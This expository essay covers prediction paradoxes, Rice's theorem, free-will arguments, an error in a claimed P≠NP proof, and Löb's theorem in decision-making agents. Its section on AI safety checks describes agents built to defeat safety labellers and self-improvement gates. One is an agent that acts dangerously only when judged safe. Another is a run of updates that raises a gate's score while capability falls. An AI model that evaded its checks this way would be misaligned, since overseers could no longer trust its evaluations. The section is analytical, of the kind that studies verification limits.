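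Lewis and Richardson consider an avoider that puts off choosing until its calculation is done. They reply that if the avoider can have unlimited time, so can the predictor. If either ever finished, the other could too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and the avoider would have to calculate forever, which they do not accept as possible even in principle. They also reject the suggestion that the predictor should make a prediction and then reverse it, because however many times the predictor reverses its prediction, the avoider copies the final version and defies it.

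The box with buttons needs no Compatibility Premise, because it calculates nothing. A fixed time for the announcement, such as 11:59, also stops the predictor from waiting until the box can no longer react, which Rummens and Cuypers think hardly counts as predicting. One box therefore defeats every predictor that has to press its buttons, which is the stronger kind of claim that Scriven could not establish. The same wiring works against all of these predictors because each one gives the box its answer. The box does not defeat predictors whose answers never reach it.

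The philosopher Victor Gijsbers has defended a version closer to Scriven's. As Takács reports it, an agent that can run a given prediction algorithm can do the opposite of the result, so every predictor that uses this algorithm fails, even if the predictor is outside the universe and announces nothing. Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem. On his account, the scenario seems paradoxical because we expect a deterministic system to be completely predictable to anyone who knows everything about it, and Turing's proof shows that it need not be. Dorst quotes him as asking "why or in what sense determinism fails to deliver predictability".

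Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but denies that undecidability underlies every version of the paradox, since nothing is undecidable in the press-red case. He adds that an external predictor could switch to another algorithm, and the agent, having no contact with the predictor, could not switch in response. Gijsbers's argument thus shows only that each method fails on some agent. Syrakos objects that the device must act by a known deadline, so undecidable questions about unlimited running time do not arise. This objection counts against deriving the paradox from the halting problem itself, but an algorithm still fails if the agent has time to run it before the deadline.

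### What a predictor inside the world can know

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) asks why anyone should expect a perfect predictor to exist in a deterministic world. She defines a natural oracle as a system inside the universe that can predict all future events from knowledge of the past. Connecting such an oracle to a device that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts would in effect send information about the future into the device's past. She compares this to the philosopher John Earman's imagined rocket, which can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch turns on if and only if a sensor detects the returning probe, so it seems that the rocket fires the probe if and only if it does not.

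Ismael answers that determinism does not imply that natural oracles are possible. In Newton's physics, no collection of past events is enough to fix a later event, since some further body could always exert a force that changes it. The past events fix the later one only if nothing else exists, and a system inside the world cannot learn this by collecting more facts. In special relativity, an influence can travel at most about 18 million kilometres between 11:59 and noon. A burst of radiation that is 17 million kilometres from the box at 11:59 could hit it before noon, and nobody near the box could have detected the burst by 11:59. So the complete state of the world fixes what happens at noon, but the part of it that could have affected the predictor by 11:59 does not. Ismael holds that classical physics satisfies "Laplacean determinism", the thesis that the complete state fixes the future,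 but not "causal determinism", the thesis that earlier events necessitate every event.

This removes a reason to expect perfect predictors, but it does not explain why the predictor fails with the box. A predictor that knows nothing about distant radiation will still usually be right if it writes its answer on a hidden piece of paper, but with the same information it will always be wrong if it has to answer by pressing a button and the box works. For a similar reason, Syrakos objects that limits on knowledge have nothing to do with the paradox. Dorst similarly responds to explanations that appeal to imprecise measurement by pointing out that one can build a device that small errors do not affect.

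The second part of Ismael's paper does explain the failure. The prediction is one of the causes of the lamp's lighting, and every calculation from the earlier facts to the lamp's behaviour has to include the prediction. She calls the effect of the prediction on the predicted event "interference". The predictor cannot hold the lamp's behaviour constant while it chooses its answer, because the answer alters that behaviour.

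Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, had earlier used the puzzle to argue that a policy of defying predictions is compatible with deterministic laws. Dorst, who defends Ismael's earlier view, says she relied on Humeanism, the theory that laws of nature are patterns in the whole history of the world, including its future. If the laws depend partly on what the box will do, a predictor cannot know them in advance. Dorst finds it mysterious how, without Humeanism, a future event could prevent a predictor from knowing the laws and the initial state and calculating correctly now. The press-red case makes this less mysterious, because the predictor can know the laws and the state and calculate that the green lamp will light. Its future meeting with the box only ensures that the button the predictor presses will not match what it knows.

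### Does the paradox refute determinism?

Syrakos argues that the paradox has no bearing on determinism, using a world of five dominoes. The first domino falls and knocks over the next, and so on down the row. A heavy block near the last domino props it up if placed in the upstream slot and lets it fall if placed in the downstream slot. A predictor must put the block in the upstream slot to signal "the last domino will fall" and in the downstream slot to signal "it will stand". Described without the word "predict", the task is to put the block upstream and have the domino fall, or to put it downstream and have the domino stand. The laws of this world permit neither, so the predictor fails because its instructions cannot be carried out, not because it lacks knowledge.

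Syrakos concludes that the case seems paradoxical because the story mixes physical events with the meanings people assign to them, and he credits Gijsbers with a similar observation. One can check this by swapping the labels on the slots, which makes every prediction come true without changing the dominoes or the laws. Still, once people have fixed the labels, no placement of the block in this world is a correct prediction. Syrakos would call that fact obvious, while Rummens and Cuypers treat it as a limit on what a system inside the world can predict. They agree that the earlier state fixes what happens, and differ mainly over whether "predicting" includes making the announcement.

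Takács draws a much stronger conclusion, that the paradox refutes scientific determinism. Following Popper and Boyd, she defines this as the doctrine that one could in principle deduce every event exactly in advance from the laws and earlier conditions. In her proof, she assumes a predictor that is right about every event and then confronts it with a contrary device. This does show that no predictor can correctly announce every event to every device.

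Whether the box refutes scientific determinism depends on who "one" is in the definition. If the doctrine requires a system inside the world to announce each result correctly, even to a contrary device, then it is false wherever someone can build the box. If it requires only that the result follow from the laws and the earlier state, the box is not a counterexample. Takács holds that an omniscient predictor cannot exist "even in a Platonic sense", but in the press-red case two steps are enough to deduce that the green lamp will light, and the deduction is valid whoever makes it.

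Takács describes her result as removing the greatest obstacle to free will, but she acknowledges that scientific determinism is logically stronger than determinism. Refuting it therefore does not refute determinism. A person who worries that events before her birth fixed her choices has no less reason to worry after learning that certain announcements of those choices would be false.

### When the predictor and the device are one system

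Takács also objects that Rummens and Cuypers overlook the case in which the predictor and the predicted agent are the same. She follows Popper in holding that once a predictor interacts with an agent, the two form a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself. She is right that a predictor facing the box must take its own button press into account. But treating the predictor and the box as one system doesn't change what happens inside it. The same signal passes between them, and the equation is still P = 1 − P.

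When a single machine both makes the prediction and controls the lamps, no separate announcement is needed. The machine can reliably do the opposite of what it predicts only if the prediction reaches the part that controls the lamps. A computer could store its prediction in a file which that part never reads, and the prediction could then be correct. A person may find it harder to keep a prediction from herself.

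Unlike the separate predictor, which pressed the wrong button, the machine may never reach a prediction at all. Syrakos imagines a computer in a sealed room that simulates everything in the room, including itself, and then uses a mechanical arm to place the block beside the dominoes. Simulating the arm's movement requires the result for the last domino, which the computer has not yet computed. If it starts from a guess and corrects the guess after each run, it alternates between "fall" and "stand" forever, like the predictor that kept switching between 0.3 and 0.7.

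Greater computing power would not remove the conflict. Ismael notes that even a solution to the halting problem would not let a contrary agent predict its own decision, because the result would become an input to that decision. (Whether people who are not contrary can predict their own choices while deliberating is a separate dispute.)

Takács argues more generally that no physical agent can predict its own decisions. Suppose the laws of nature and a complete description of Peter's brain and its surroundings together imply that he will choose tea. A computer shows Peter this result. Reading it changes his brain, so the description is no longer accurate, and the correct prediction may now be different.

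The argument has a gap, because in ordinary logic adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. If L and S imply that Peter will choose tea, they still imply it when we add the fact that he reads the screen. So if reading the screen leads him to choose coffee, L and S never implied tea, and S must have left out the screen. A complete S would include the screen and Peter's reaction to it. His reaction function then determines which prediction, if any, the screen can correctly show. If he would choose tea whatever he read, "tea" is correct, but if he always does the opposite of what he reads, no prediction on the screen is correct. The fact that reading a prediction changes his brain does not establish which reaction function he has.

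### MacKay's argument about belief

Takács adapts this case from MacKay, whose own argument depends on whether the agent believes the prediction. Suppose scientists examine Mary's brain without disturbing it and write a complete description of its state an hour from now. If Mary reads the description and believes it, her brain changes, and the description is no longer accurate. The scientists could try to write one that would be accurate if she believed it, but it would be inaccurate if she didn't, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that no prediction of her choice binds Mary whether or not she believes it, and that her choice therefore remains logically indeterminate until she makes it.

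The argument is more convincing for brain states than for choices. Believing a description presumably changes the brain, so no complete description of the brain is accurate both when the person believes it and when they don't. But two different brain states can lead to the same choice. If Mary will refuse to put her hand in a fire whether or not she believes the prediction that she will refuse, the prediction is correct either way.

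As Rummens and Cuypers explain, MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would remain true whether or not the subject learned of it or believed it. But "The kettle will boil at eight" is true if the kettle boils at eight, even if someone would have unplugged it on hearing the prediction. MacKay accepted that, by his standard, no statement about a future human action is true or false. Evans and Landsberg replied in 1972 that this standard assumes what he needed to prove about freedom and determinism.

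Rummens and Cuypers reject the assumption, which they find in MacKay and most of his critics, that freedom requires unpredictability. If a man helps his neighbour repair a shed because he sees no good reason not to, he may be free even if someone correctly predicted that he would help. Unpredictability is also not enough for freedom, since a machine without a will can defy every prediction that reaches it. Rummens and Cuypers conjecture that people in a deterministic world have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear, meaning that they can act on a prediction or against it, while the box with two lamps can only act against it.

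## Why no program predicts every program, and what that leaves possible

The box with two lamps defeats a predictor only when someone presses one of its buttons, but an agent like Gijsbers's needs no buttons because it runs the prediction algorithm itself. Some arguments about free will combine such agents with the halting problem, which no program can solve because none can determine, for every program, whether it halts. According to these arguments, if a person's decisions result from a computation, then no method can predict her choices, and she cannot predict them herself.

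In this section, a predictor is a program that takes the text of another program and outputs what that program will return. It may use any method, such as running the program or searching its text for patterns. For now, the programs it predicts take no input and return 0 or 1 if they halt.

### The contrary program

Let P be a total predictor, one that always halts with the answer 0 or 1. By the recursion theorem, there is a program D that does the following:

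```
D:
  let r be my own text
  run P on r, and call the answer x
  return 1 - x
```

Since P halts on every text, D halts too. If P answers 0, D returns 1, and if P answers 1, D returns 0. So P is wrong about D, whatever method P uses.

Suppose P runs a program for a million steps, reports the output if there is one by then, and otherwise answers 0. Like the simulation inside `brief`, the simulated D cannot finish in time, so P answers 0 and D returns 1. Raising the limit to a billion steps would create a new predictor that is correct about this D but has a contrary program of its own.

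In the usual proof about the halting problem, the predictor instead answers "halts" or "runs forever", and the contrary program loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". D always halts, so the difficulty of detecting endless loops cannot be the only reason prediction fails. Any total predictor is wrong about at least one program that halts, so it fails even if we accept any answer about programs that run forever.

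### Predictors that may stay silent

The proof works only if P is total, meaning that it gives an answer for every program. A partial predictor S can simply run the program it receives and report the output. If the program returns 1, S answers 1, and if the program runs forever, so does S, so S never gives a wrong answer. The contrary program for S needs its own output before it can return anything, as `same` does. Neither it nor S ever halts, so there is no prediction for the program to contradict.

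A program can predict every program that halts if it has unlimited time and is allowed to run forever on programs that don't halt. No program can always give an answer and also be right about every program that halts.

Another compromise is a predictor that may give no answer but never gives a false one. It can answer 0, 1 or "never", which means that the program runs forever. Its contrary program returns 0 if the answer is 1, and returns 1 if the answer is 0 or "never". Any of the three answers would be false, so the predictor gives none, and the contrary program runs forever waiting for one. Anyone who knows that the predictor gives no false answers can follow this reasoning and correctly answer "never". A programmer could add that answer to the predictor as a special case, but the improved predictor would have a new contrary program.

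A predictor can also be total and never wrong if it may answer "don't know". Its contrary program returns 0 if the predictor answers 1 about it, and 1 otherwise. To avoid being wrong, the predictor has to answer "don't know", so the program returns 1. An observer can find out that it returns 1 by running it.

### From "each predictor fails" to "some program is unpredictable"

The proof shows that for every total predictor P there is a program D about which P is wrong. The argument about free will needs the claim that there is a program D about which every total predictor is wrong. Logicians call the move from the first claim to the second a quantifier shift, because it changes the order of "for every" and "there is".

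The second claim is false. A program with no input returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever. One predictor always answers 0, another always answers 1, and a third always answers "never". One of these three predictors is therefore right about D.

A constant answer may be right only by luck if nobody knows which constant to choose. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) similarly notes that a table of correct answers exists for any finite set of inputs to an agent, but that there need not be a program that produces these tables for larger and larger sets. But for the contrary program D of a total predictor P, we can find the right constant by running P on D and subtracting its answer from 1.

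Every total predictor is wrong about the same agent, an interpreter, on at least one input, and this comes closer to what the argument needs. An interpreter is a program that takes the text of any program as input and runs it. A total predictor that was right about the interpreter on every input would be right about every program, which is impossible. The input a predictor gets wrong still depends on the predictor, and on any single input one of the three constant answers is right. Franco and Gershenson prove a result of this kind about an agent that runs a tool on its input and takes a dangerous action only if the tool finishes.

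Even when no general method exists, a particular agent can know a good deal about itself. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, sketches a proof that an agent cannot work out, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how far ahead its own predictions stay accurate. In a particular environment, this can be easy. Suppose a number doubles at every step and the agent's measurement of it may be off by up to one thousandth. The error is at most 0.512 after nine steps but may reach 1.024 after ten, so an agent that tolerates errors below 1 can calculate that its predictions are good for nine steps.

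### Which questions Rice's theorem covers

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about halting to almost every question about what programs compute. A property of programs is behavioural if, whenever one program has it, so does every program that computes the same function. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no total program correctly decides which programs have it.

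The contrary program proves this too. Let a be a program with the property and b a program without it, and suppose that a total program P answers "yes" or "no" for every program text. The recursion theorem provides this program:

```
D:
  let r be my own text
  run P on r
  if the answer is "yes", run b on my input
  otherwise, run a on my input
```

P is wrong about D whichever answer it gives. If P answers "yes", D computes the same function as b and so lacks the property. If P answers "no", D computes the same function as a and so has the property.

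What an agent will do on a given input is a behavioural question, so the theorem covers it. Many other questions about programs are not behavioural:

| Question about a program | Behavioural? | Can a total program answer it for every program? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it return 0 on input 5? | yes | no |
| Does it halt on every input? | yes | no |
| Is its text shorter than twenty characters? | no | yes |
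| Does it halt on input 5 within 1,000 steps? | no | yes |
| Does it reach its last line on input 5? | no | no |

The question about 1,000 steps is not behavioural because a fast and a slow program may compute the same function. A predictor can answer it by running the program for 1,000 steps. The question in the last row, whether a program reaches its last line, is also outside Rice's theorem, but it is undecidable. One can rewrite any program so that it reaches its last line exactly when it halts, so a total program that answered this question would solve the halting problem.

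The theorem also applies only to predictors that must handle every program. Programs that have no loops and never run other programs all halt, so a predictor can simply run them. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will and physics, says it is easy to tell whether most programs that arise in practice halt. The essay compares this with people, whose behaviour may be largely predictable even though nobody can write a program that anticipates every decision they make.

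### Predicting before a deadline

Real decisions have deadlines, so suppose an agent that has not answered after T steps counts as having answered 0. A total predictor can then be right about every agent by running each one for T steps and reporting the result. This does not settle whether a predictor can answer before the agent acts.

If P answers within t steps, D needs those t steps plus the time to write out its own text and subtract. For example, if P takes a million steps on D and the rest of D takes 500, D returns the opposite answer at step 1,000,500, and P is wrong if the deadline is later than that. The predictor that runs each agent until the deadline avoids this error. Its contrary program has not answered when time runs out, so it counts as answering 0, which is also what the predictor outputs. But the predictor has used at least T steps, so its correct answer comes too late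 to be a forecast.

With a fixed deadline, a predictor could avoid being contradicted by storing an enormous table of answers, because its contrary program would run out of time while still writing out its own text. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns ruled this out in 1965 by letting the deadline grow with the length of the input. Their task was to give, on input k, the opposite of what program number k answers on input k before the deadline. No program can do this within the deadline on every input, because program number k fails on input k. A slower program can do it by simulating program number k until the deadline.

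This too is a limit on general methods. If P spends a million steps counting and then answers 0, anyone who notices this knows at once that D will return 1. The theorem also concerns the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a predictor on a computer a thousand times as fast as the agent's can take twice as many steps as the agent and still finish long before it. The agent then has no time to repeat the predictor's calculation.

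### Lloyd's explanation of why people feel free

Lloyd (2012), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses both the halting problem and the theorem about deadlines to explain why people regard themselves as free. He defines a decider as anything that takes in a question and returns yes or no, and assumes that a computer could in principle simulate any decider that obeys the known laws of physics. He correctly argues that no program can tell, for every decider and every question, what the decider will answer or whether it will answer at all. He is also right that a program can tell if silence at a deadline counts as "no", but that any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider.

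Lloyd then concludes that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating her whole decision-making process, and that anyone else predicting it must, on average, do at least as much computation as she does. The proof supports neither conclusion. It shows that each prediction method has at least one hard case, but not how hard the average case is. It also doesn't apply to each decision separately, since a decider may deliberate for an hour and then do what she always does.

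In an appendix to the paper, Lloyd describes having lunch with his wife at the same restaurant in Santa Fe for years. He would study the menu at length, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew all along he would. He tells the story to show that a choice may be inscrutable to the person who makes it but not to others. The two theorems, however, apply equally to the decider and any other predictor, so they cannot explain why he failed to foresee an order that his wife predicted easily.

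Lloyd also treats self-prediction separately. He gives each decider a second input, which may contain a description of another decider. If this input is empty, the decider answers the question herself. Otherwise, she simulates the decider described there and gives that decider's answer. When asked to predict her own decision, she simulates herself, so any answer she gives is correct. She runs forever only on questions that she would never have decided.

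Consider a decider who answers "no" to every question when the second input is empty, and who simulates other deciders when asked about them. She is as capable of computation as Lloyd requires, and she can correctly state her own decision on every question. With one extra line in her program, she could recognise her own description and answer "no" without simulating anything. But she cannot tell, for every decider she might have to simulate, whether the simulation will end. In that sense, Lloyd is right that she cannot answer all questions about her future behaviour.

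Lloyd proposes a test of four questions for whether one is likely to believe oneself free. Am I a decider? Do I use reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can I at least partly model and simulate myself and other deciders? Can I predict my own decisions beforehand? Lloyd holds that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. He is right if the last question covers every decision in every possible situation, including the simulations. But if it covers only the decider's own decisions, a decider that always decides "no" can truthfully answer yes to all four.

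Lloyd claims only to explain the impression of free will and leaves open whether it is correct. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, argue that the speed of a prediction cannot settle that question. They imagine a cook who makes an omelette because he remembers his late wife. The night before, scientists scanned his flat and set a computer, locked in a safe, to simulate it. The simulation may finish half an hour before breakfast or some time after. Krumm and Müller argue that the cook's choice should count as free in both cases or in neither.

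They think it matters more whether the simulation must contain something that corresponds to the cook's memories and feelings. If it must, one can say that those thoughts are the source of the decision, since any computer that reproduces the decision also reproduces them. They conjecture that an interpreter reproduces the outputs of most programs by some form of step-by-step simulation. They do not prove this, and they note that its truth may depend on the order of the quantifiers. Each interpreter may have to simulate many programs in full, but these programs may differ between interpreters. Many interpreters, but not all, might therefore have to simulate a particular cook.

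### An argument for a will outside physics

Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, hold that free will is a third kind of causation, distinct from determinism and chance, and that it comes from an uncomputable process outside physics. To support this, they suppose that a program A can predict what any agent will choose on any input. They then define an agent R that receives a program text p, uses A to predict what p will choose when given p as input, and chooses the opposite. When R receives its own text, its choice must differ from A's prediction. They conclude that A never halts in this case.

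This is the contrary program again, and it shows that A cannot be both total and always right. But the inference to a will outside physics relies on using the letter A for two different things. Earlier in the paper, A stands for the process by which an agent exercises its will, and in the proof it stands for the predictor. Nayakar and Srikanth infer that the part of the agent responsible for A must be inaccessible to physics, but the proof concerns only the predictor. If A is a program, then R is also a program, only a few lines longer, and an ordinary computer can run it, so the agent that defeats the predictor has no uncomputable part.

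Their own examples also include a free but predictable agent, a saint with so much free will that he always overcomes his impulses and chooses the good. A program that answers "good" every time predicts him perfectly. *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) rejects the appeal to uncomputability for a related reason, which is that the appeal identifies free will with unpredictability instead of with genuine freedom.

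### Contrary agents and safety checks

Two 2026 papers apply the contrary program to automated checks on AI systems. Franco and Gershenson model an AI agent as a program that repeatedly asks a computer to run other programs and reads the results. They prove that every total program that labels agents safe or unsafe mislabels some total agent. This agent runs the labelling program on its own text. If the label is "unsafe", the agent makes only harmless requests, and if the label is "safe", it makes a dangerous one.

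Franco and Gershenson prove only that no single total program labels every agent correctly, although the title of their paper suggests that nobody can verify the safety of any agent. They consider the reply that a check might cover only some agents, and answer that deciding which agents it covers is "the same problem in a different coat". That answer is fair if the check must sort arbitrary agents into those it can judge and those it cannot, but it does not apply if a developer builds only agents of a simple form that anyone can recognise from the text, such as agents that can request nothing except three harmless programs. Their argument that lists of approved programs fail assumes that the list includes an interpreter, which lets an agent run programs that are not on the list.

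They also show that the question is decidable when memory, the size of numbers and running time are limited, as long as a program can check which requests count as dangerous. Deciding it may still be impractical, because the number of steps to simulate can grow exponentially with the agent's memory.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study a gate, a total program that decides whether to replace an agent with a proposed new version. In their simplest case, a program is good if it returns 1 on input 0, and the current agent is not good. By the recursion theorem, there is a candidate that returns 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a bad candidate or rejects a good one. A gate can avoid the first error by rejecting everything, or the second by accepting everything. Moser and colleagues add that hiding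 the gate's text may stop an attacker from building such a candidate, but the candidate still exists, so the gate still can't be guaranteed to judge every candidate correctly.

If "good" means returning 1 within T steps, a gate can test each candidate for T steps and make no errors. A candidate that runs this gate inside itself cannot finish in time, so it fails the test. But the gate no longer tests what a candidate can do without a time limit. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs that attempt ten tasks. The original program solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count. Each of five updates makes the program solve one task fast enough to count and stop solving another. The gate's score rises from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks solved falls from 10 to 5.

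### A worked error: a claimed proof that P ≠ NP

In the July preprint *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications*, Altman (2026) uses a contrary program to argue that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in complexity theory. P here is a class of problems, not a predictor. It consists of the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP consists of those for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer within such a time. Most experts believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

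The July preprint numbers the machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, and assigns to machine i the strings of zeros and ones of a certain length, which is 2 for machine 1, 4 for machine 2 and 16 for machine 3. It makes two assumptions:

- The numbering is acceptable, which implies that every partial computable function has a machine on the list and that the recursion theorem applies.
- Machine i halts on every string of its assigned length, and either accepts or rejects it.

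If machine i accepts at least one string of the assigned length, let Lᵢ be the set of strings of that length that it rejects. Otherwise, let Lᵢ be empty. A predictor family is a program G that takes a number i and produces a machine that accepts exactly the strings in Lᵢ. The preprint's theorem is that no predictor family exists.

But the second assumption makes it easy to construct one. To decide whether a string v is in Lᵢ, a program can run machine i on every string of that machine's assigned length. It answers yes if the machine accepts at least one string and rejects v, and no otherwise. For machine 2 this takes sixteen runs, and every run halts by assumption. The method is slow, but the definition of a predictor family sets no time limit.

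The preprint's proof modifies G(i) so that it always accepts the string of zeros. The recursion theorem then gives a number e such that machine e computes the same function as the modified G(e). Machine e accepts the string of zeros, so Lₑ consists of exactly the strings that machine e rejects. For any other string x of the right length, machine e accepts x if and only if G(e) does, and G(e) accepts x if and only if machine e rejects it. Altman infers from this contradiction that G does not exist.

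If G is the brute-force method, G(e) has to run machine e on every string of the assigned length, including x, before it can answer about x. If all those runs halted, G(e) would give the opposite of machine e's answer about x, although the two are supposed to agree. So at least one run never halts, and G(e) waits forever for it. Machine e therefore halts on the string of zeros and on no other string of its assigned length. This violates the second assumption, so the contradiction doesn't count against G.

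The two assumptions conflict even without a predictor. An acceptable numbering covers every partial computable function, including the one that is undefined on every input, so it includes a machine that never halts on any input. The brute-force predictor still works if the first assumption is removed, and removing the second does not repair the proof that P ≠ NP. The preprint derives that result from a problem called MIS, which asks whether a list of strings of the length assigned to machine i contains at least one member of Lᵢ. It argues that a fast program for MIS would yield a predictor family. But a slow program would yield one too, so if no predictor family existed, no program could solve MIS. Every problem in NP can be solved, at least slowly, by trying all possible proofs, so MIS would not be in NP.

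The August version of *A Predictor-Impossibility Theorem and Applications* (Altman 2026) removes the conflict. Machines may now run forever, but a string of length n counts as accepted by machine i only if the machine accepts it within nⁱ steps. The set to predict, now called Cᵢ, contains the strings of the assigned length that machine i does not accept in time, apart from one special string that serves as padding. The new theorem is that, for each k, the set of strings that machine k accepts in time differs from Cₖ. This is correct, and its proof no longer uses the recursion theorem.

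However, the later argument still relies on the old conclusion that no predictor family exists, which the new theorem does not imply. The theorem shows that machine k cannot predict Cₖ, but a machine with a different number may be able to. A program can determine whether a string is in Cₖ by running machine k on it until the clock runs out and then reversing the answer. This gives a predictor family.

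The same method solves MIS quickly when the input lists its strings in full, as the August version's formula for the input's length assumes. That version requires a long list. In the simplest case, an input for machine 4 contains at least 16³ = 4,096 strings of length 16, or 65,536 symbols. The clock stops each run after 16⁴ = 65,536 steps, so running the machine on all 4,096 strings takes about 268 million steps, not counting simulation overhead. That is less than the square of the input's length. A similar bound, with some fixed power in place of the square, holds for the other machines, so MIS in this form belongs to P.

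## An agent that proves what it will do

No program predicts every program, but a program can prove facts about one particular program, including itself. An agent that knows its own program and its surroundings might use such proofs to make decisions. For each action, it can try to prove how much it gets if it takes that action, and then pick the action with the highest amount. A common worry is that the agent might also prove which action it will take. Its other actions would then be impossible, and it would have nothing to compare.

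The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note. It takes the 5 dollars because it has found a valid proof that if it takes the 10 dollars, it gets nothing.

### The agent and its universe

The agent below is a small version of one that Benson-Tilsen (2014) analyses in *UDT with Known Search Order*. Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates each policy by what follows from assuming that the agent's program adopts it.

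```
universe:
  return whatever agent returns

agent:
  for each action a (5 or 10):
    go through the list of amounts for a, in order
    stop at the first amount u for which S proves
      "agent = a → universe = u"
    record u as the value of a
  return the action with the highest recorded value

list for action 5:   5, 0, 10
list for action 10:  0, 5, 10
```

S is a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, and "agent = 5" means the program `agent` returns 5. We assume S is sound, meaning everything it proves is true. No ordinary program can determine, for every sentence, whether S proves it, so we give the agent a provability oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions in one step.

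S can prove "agent = 5 → universe = 5" and "agent = 10 → universe = 10" from the text of `universe` alone, so the agent always finds some amount for each action. If it recorded these two amounts, it would take the 10 dollars. But the list for action 10 begins with 0, so if S also proves "agent = 10 → universe = 0", the agent records 0 and never reaches 10.

### Two meanings of "if I take 10"

The arrow stands for the material conditional, so P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false. If the agent takes 5, then "agent = 10" is false, so every sentence that begins with "agent = 10 →" is true, including both "agent = 10 → universe = 0" and "agent = 10 → universe = 10". Vladimir Slepnev, who designed an earlier agent of this kind, gives the example that a different choice would, in this sense, have made Santa appear.

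A person who asks "What do I get if I take 10?" usually wants a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if she took it. In this universe she would get 10 dollars. The sentence "If I take 10, I get 0" is therefore false as a counterfactual, though it is true as a material conditional. The agent mistakenly treats the material conditional as a counterfactual.

S proves the misleading conditional, "agent = 10 → universe = 0", exactly when it proves that the agent will not take 10. If S proves "agent ≠ 10", it proves every conditional that begins with "agent = 10". Conversely, if S proves the misleading conditional, it also proves "agent ≠ 10", because it proves "agent = 10 → universe = 10" and the universe cannot return two amounts. A spurious proof is a valid proof of a conditional that is true only because the agent does not take the action.

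One could avoid spurious proofs by replacing the agent with the constant 10 in the code of `universe` and computing the result. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this would give the right values in his model, but he keeps the conditionals about the agent because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. A universe may contain a second program that computes the same function as the agent using different code, and replacing only the agent would leave that program unchanged. Replacing every copy would require finding them all first, which is a large part of the original problem.

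### Löb's theorem

To show that S really does prove "agent = 5", we need a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ be the standard formula of arithmetic for "S proves φ". It satisfies three derivability conditions:

- D1: if S proves φ, then S proves □φ.
- D2: S proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: S proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because S can check any particular proof. D2 expresses the fact that a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can be joined into a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 formalised inside S.

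Löb's theorem states that if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ. This is surprising because □φ → φ means only that if S proves φ, then φ is true. One might expect S to prove this for every φ, including any that it does not prove.

The proof that Halbach and Visser give in *The Henkin Sentence* begins with the diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to □λ → φ. S then proves each of these lines:

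1. □φ → φ (the theorem's assumption)
2. λ ↔ (□λ → φ) (diagonal lemma)
3. □λ → □(□λ → φ) (from 2 by D1 and D2)
4. □λ → (□□λ → □φ) (from 3 by D2)
5. □λ → □□λ (D3)
6. □λ → □φ (from 4 and 5)
7. □λ → φ (from 6 and 1)
8. λ (from 7 and 2)
9. □λ (from 8 by D1)
10. φ (from 9 and 7)

If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that S is consistent. If S proves this claim, it therefore also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

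The theorem also applies to programs that look for proofs about themselves:

```
hopeful:
  go through all proofs in S, in order of length
  if one of them proves "hopeful returns 1", return 1
```

S proves that the search finds any proof that exists, so it also proves that if "`hopeful` returns 1" is provable, then `hopeful` returns 1. By Löb's theorem, S proves that `hopeful` returns 1, so the search succeeds and `hopeful` returns 1. The earlier program `same` never halts because it has to simulate its own entire run, but a proof about `hopeful` can be much shorter than the run it describes.

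### The spurious proof step by step

S can work with the text of `agent`, including the two lists of amounts. It proves:

1. agent = 5 → universe = 5. (from the text of `universe`)
2. The agent records 5 as the value of action 5. (from 1 by D1, since 5 comes first on that list)
3. □(agent = 5) → □(agent ≠ 10). (the agent returns only one number)
4. □(agent = 5) → □(agent = 10 → universe = 0). (from 3, since a false antecedent makes the conditional true)
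5. □(agent = 5) → the agent records 0 as the value of action 10. (from 4, since 0 comes first on that list)
6. □(agent = 5) → agent = 5. (from 2 and 5, since 5 is more than 0)
7. agent = 5. (from 6 by Löb's theorem)

Since S is sound, the agent takes the 5 dollars.

The derivation depends on the search order at steps 2 and 5, which move from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on that proof". Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps do not hold for every agent. If the list for action 10 began with 10, the agent would record 10 and take the 10 dollars. Suppose instead that the list for action 5 began with 0 and the list for action 10 began with 10. A similar derivation would then prove "agent = 10", and the agent would correctly take the 10 dollars, but for a bad reason, having recorded 0 as the value of taking the 5 dollars.

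### Proofs that exist and proofs that the agent finds

An agent without an oracle has to search for proofs one by one and stop at some point, so a statement can be provable even if the agent can't prove it before it acts. If a program halts, S has a proof of what it returns, which traces the run step by step. So if the agent takes 10, S proves "agent = 10", and hence also "agent = 5 → universe = 0" and every other conditional about taking 5. These proofs don't affect the agent's choice if it would find them only after it had acted.

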